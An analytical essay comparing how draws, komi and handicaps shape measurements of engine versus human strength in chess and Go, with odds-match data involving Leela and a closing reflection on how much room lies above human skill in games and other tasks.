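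Draws obscure the size of the difference in strength more than they obscure which player is stronger. In a thousand games under the second rule, the stronger player would win about 23, lose about 4 and draw the rest. Although the Elo difference is thirteen or fourteen times smaller than under the first rule, an observer would need only a little over five times as many games to be equally sure which player was stronger.

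The draw margin has helped people in real games too. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a match of even games between a grandmaster and an early version of Leela, an open-source chess engine. Tang scored 4 of a possible 44 points, 3 from six draws and 1 from his only win. One participant in hyperpape's thread thought draws were the only reason humans had held out against chess programs for so long. hyperpape recalled a related argument that engines draw with each other more often as they get better, so an improved engine may lose fewer games without winning many more.

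In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Ed Felten uses a similar idea to estimate how far chess engines are from perfect play. If 1% of a player's moves are mistakes and a game lasts 50 moves, the player makes one mistake every two games on average and, Felten reasons, plays half of all games perfectly. The player breaks even in those games against a perfect opponent, or "God", and so scores at least 25% overall. God's rating is therefore at most about 200 Elo points higher. (If mistakes are independent, 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of games have none, and the limit is closer to 150 points.) Felten cites research by Ken Regan that puts the "Rating of God" at around 3,600. The best engines were then rated 3,400 to 3,500, and Felten expected ratings to level off within a few years.

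The argument depends on what counts as a mistake. In a drawn chess position, any move that keeps the draw is perfect, even if it makes the rest of the game much harder. In Go, a move that loses a point or two from a tied position loses the game. A Go player with a 1% chance of error on each of 120 moves would play only 30% of games perfectly and, at fair komi, could be about 300 Elo points below a perfect player.

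### Rules that could be otherwise

The contrast between the two games comes partly from scoring conventions. If fair komi is a whole number, perfect play at that komi also ends in a tie, and KataGo already ties many of its games against itself at a komi of 7. If Go organisers counted every margin within seven points as a draw, engines would draw with each other far more often, and someone who saw only the results might conclude that Go engines had little room left to improve.

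The new rule would help Shin much less. With the spread assumed earlier, his expected score against KataGo in even games would rise only from about 3% to 6%, because most of his losses would be by more than seven points. A draw margin can almost completely erase a one-point difference, but not a 21-point one.

Chess could also become more like Go if every game had a winner, as a half-point komi ensures in Go. Armageddon games, which some tournaments use to break ties, do this by counting a draw as a win for Black, and White usually gets more time in return. If top players and engines played only such games, their results would show small differences in skill more clearly.

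Go would still have an advantage over chess for measurement, because every game played to the end has a score. Losing by half a point and losing by 30 both count as a loss, but the score shows how close the game was. A chess engine may report that White is 0.6 pawns ahead, but the game itself can end only in a win, a loss or a draw.

### Stones and missing pieces

Chess has handicaps called odds, in which the stronger side starts without a pawn or a piece. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs versions of Leela built for these games, estimates the size of each handicap in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). He counts the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, a knight as about 3, a bishop as 3.5, a rook as 4 and a queen as 8. He thinks the usual values of 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen apply to endgames, not to the start of the game.

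Handicaps increase much less evenly in chess than in Go. In Go, each extra stone from two to nine adds about 12 to 17 points. In chess, removing a knight is already a huge handicap, removing a rook instead adds little, and removing a queen instead of a rook doubles the total handicap. Organisers can fill some of the gaps by removing combinations of pieces. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results for a dozen combinations, from two knights up to a queen and two rooks, though often with too few games for firm conclusions.

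Recent games between Leela and grandmasters help measure the difference between a knight handicap and a rook handicap. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight (Kaufman 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*) and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. His score rose from 12.5% to 32%, so the rook was worth about 210 Elo points more to him than the knight. Kaufman noted that Nakamura also had the first move in eight of the fourteen rook games, while Leela had better hardware than in the knight match.

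The step appears to be nearly the same in slow games. Players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move at a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025. Afterwards, Kaufman estimated that a player would break even with Leela at an International Chess Federation (FIDE) rating of about 2,600 with an extra knight and 2,400 with an extra rook, a difference of 200 points. In a passage quoted in titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, Kaufman values the first knight much more highly, at around 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is about as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster.

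Like a stone in Go, a knight is worth fewer Elo points to weaker players. Kaufman, then rated about 2,400, thought he could give a knight to a player rated 1,800, who could give one to a 1,400, who could give one to an 1,100. For average eight-year-olds, he estimated the knight was worth perhaps 50 points, since one of them will probably lose a piece by accident.

The table gives the human scores in some of these matches. Dates and times come from Leela's developers and from Kaufman's forum posts.

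| Date | Player | Leela gave | Time for the player | Player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 7 of 10 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 3 of 18 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 4.5 of 14 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 4.5 of 8 |
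| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 0.5 of 9 |
| By June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 2 of 16 |
| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 4.5 of 14 |
| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | 20 of 34 |

Between the matches with Navara and Liang, whose ratings were almost identical, Leela's developers switched to a network trained for odds games. The human score fell from Navara's 70% to Liang's 32%, equivalent to about 280 Elo points, although Leela did not have to become any better at even games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) credits the new network with a tremendous improvement. The network had an early success in Lenderman's unofficial match, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). A dedicated handicap engine for Go might make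 a similar gain.

In both games, humans do better against engines when they have more time. Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2,473, beat Leela in a classical match with two wins, one loss and five draws. Caruana was second in the world rankings but had only three minutes, and he lost by 8.5 to 0.5. Both results are in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). According to Leela Chess Zero, the engine's performance rating at rook odds was 2,909 in blitz against leading grandmasters but only 2,321 in the slow Jerusalem games. Kaufman thinks human playing strength usually differs by around 500 points between these time limits, so the 588-point gap suggests that odds games increase the effect of time. Professionals have also done much better against Go engines in slow two-stone games than in fast ones.

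### How odds change the game

A handicap stone adds to Black's position, but the game is still recognisably Go. In chess, missing pieces change which plans work. As titotal explains, the simplest plan for a player who is a queen ahead is to exchange everything else. By the usual piece values, that player starts with 39 points of material against 30, which is 30% more. After all the knights and bishops are exchanged, the totals are 27 and 18, and the advantage is 50%. A 20-point lead in Go does not grow in this way, although it becomes safer as the board fills up.

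Leela's odds versions therefore avoid exchanges. Another participant in Kaufman's thread thought this trick worked only against people, but Kaufman argued that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 against any opponent. When Leela played without its queen and the opponent without a knight, Leela often aimed for blocked positions where the opponent could hardly make progress without giving material back. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that human wins at these odds took more than 70 moves on average.

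Which piece the engine gives up also matters. titotal, an amateur who estimated his strength at about 1,100 on FIDE's scale, played the engine Stockfish at several odds. He won nine of ten games with an extra queen and about half of a handful of games with two extra bishops. With an extra rook, he lost around 20 games before his first draw and played another 30 before he won. Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook by the standard piece values, but a rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, so having an extra one gave him almost no advantage in the opening.

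Draws help the weaker player in even chess games, but they can help the engine when it gives odds. A Go engine that gives two stones, worth 21 points, and wins back only 20 loses the game. Leela can give a rook, win back only part of its value and still draw. Of the 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem, eight were drawn and humans won five. In each of those five wins, the human scored at least 97% accuracy on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with an engine's.

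### Ratings from two games

Go and chess ratings can't be compared directly, because the two pools of players are separate and the starting value of each scale is arbitrary. Shin's rating of almost 3,700 and Magnus Carlsen's of around 2,840 therefore don't show that Shin is better at Go than Carlsen is at chess. Even within chess, the bot that gave a queen for a knight had, for the same games, a performance rating of about 2,614 on FIDE's classical scale, 2,860 on Lichess's blitz scale and 3,036 on Chess.com's.

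Rating differences are a better basis for comparison. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives Stockfish a rating of 3,545 and Carlsen 2,839. If both ratings were on one scale, Carlsen would score 1.7% against Stockfish in even games, equivalent to three or four draws in a hundred games. That is close to the 3% calculated for Shin against KataGo. But engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines, so the two ratings may not be comparable. Even equal scores would not show that Carlsen and Shin were equally far from perfect play.

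Game length and draws also affect the Elo gap. A player who wins 60% of single games is 70 Elo points ahead. In best-of-three matches, the same player would win 65% of the time and be 106 points ahead, with no change in skill. A long game resembles such a match because luck can even out over more decisions. Go games are much longer than chess games, and most chess games between strong players can end in a draw, so the same Elo gap represents different differences in skill in the two games.

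### Close to the ceiling, or hopelessly behind it?

On the evidence, the best humans are within a few stones of perfect play, and writers have drawn almost opposite conclusions from gaps like this. One view is that people have nearly mastered Go. The saying that a top professional could play God on three stones reflects this view, and zermelo would call any player who did not need a stone close to perfect. In moha's thread, gennan expected a 25-kyu beginner to lose about 500 points a game and an amateur 2 dan about 150. Shin is probably 31 to 51 points from perfect play, so by those figures he has covered roughly nine tenths of the distance from beginner to perfect player.

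*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) takes the other view, arguing that human-level skill is a small region in the range of possible skill and that a program passes quickly from far below it to far above it. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, joked that AI had been about as good as the best Go players for a week in late January. He based his argument on AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, which was still under way when he wrote the essay. He thought Lee might be outclassed without the board showing it, because AlphaGo played only to make sure of winning, even by half a point. For all anyone knew, he wrote, AlphaGo could also win while giving Lee a one-stone handicap.

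After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added that the loss partly invalidated the essay and that the engine was probably "superhuman with bugs". Engines have since given leading professionals two stones and won, which supports his guess about the handicap. His claim about a week in January is harder to defend. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of human beginners to above the best professionals. Only the last part, from strong professional to beyond all professionals, was quick.

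Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, asks the same question about chess: would Stockfish crush Carlsen because computers are extraordinarily good at the game, or because people are bad at it? In Go, frequent disagreement with an engine is weaker evidence of bad human play than it sounds. *A ceiling for human expertise* points out that AlphaGo Zero's network failed to predict at least half of professional moves. But if Shin disagrees with KataGo on 60 of his 120 moves and loses 21 points to it, he loses an average of only 0.35 points per disagreement.

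Both views can be correct because they answer different questions. Shin plays most moves about as well as they can be played, but he would still lose nearly every even game because his small losses add up to more than the game's usual variation. Points show how good human moves are, while the chance of winning is what matters when deciding whether to bet on Shin in an even game. It is a mistake to infer one from the other, for instance by concluding from 60 straight losses that professionals understood almost nothing about Go.

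### Beyond a game with a best score

Neither view carries over easily to tasks beyond board games. Go has a best score, and no player, however intelligent, can force a higher one against correct replies. Nobody knows the best possible cancer drug or the best way to run a city, so it is unclear how close people have come to either. There may be little left to gain, or the best methods may depend on facts nobody has discovered.

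Yudkowsky expects far more room above human ability outside Go, which he considers much less rich than the real world. He gives the example of someone from the eleventh century who is shown the design of an air conditioner. They would not see why it could cool a house, because they did not know how pressure and heat are related. A Go professional may not understand an engine's move either, but knows all the rules of the game.

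Others expect less room because the future is hard to predict. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) discusses the argument that small uncertainties grow until further thinking no longer helps, as in a long-range weather forecast. The paper replies that a limit to prediction does not show that humans are near it. It cites a forecasting tournament in which the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead. The paper also cites research in which experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers. Both results can be true because the room above ordinary human skill differs from task to task.

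Go players also have unusually good conditions for learning. They play the same game thousands of times and find out within hours whether they won. The 2016 paper lists chess masters and weather forecasters among the professions where experience produces real expertise, and parole officers and clinical psychologists among those where it often does not. Feedback for parole officers and clinical psychologists can be late or unclear. People are therefore probably closer to the best possible performance in Go than in most work of that kind, although they still misjudged Go openings for decades.

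It is equally risky to assume that a small difference in skill always means defeat. titotal used his wins with an extra queen to argue that people with far greater resources could defeat a more intelligent AI. He acknowledged that real conflicts, unlike chess, involve secrets, betrayal and new technology, which favour the more intelligent side. A player with a large enough advantage in resources can still beat a stronger one, but titotal's wins made this look easier than it is because his opponent, Stockfish, had no training for odds games. In one-minute games against players rated over 3,000 on Lichess, the Leela version that starts without its queen had 338 wins, 50 draws and 58 losses by January 2025, as Kaufman reported in the thread with Blass.

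A small difference in skill is decisive mainly when two sides compete for a single prize. Two companies bidding for the same contract are much like Go players with a half-point komi, because the slightly better bid wins everything. But a doctor who makes the right diagnosis 96% of the time helps almost as many patients as one who is right 97% of the time.
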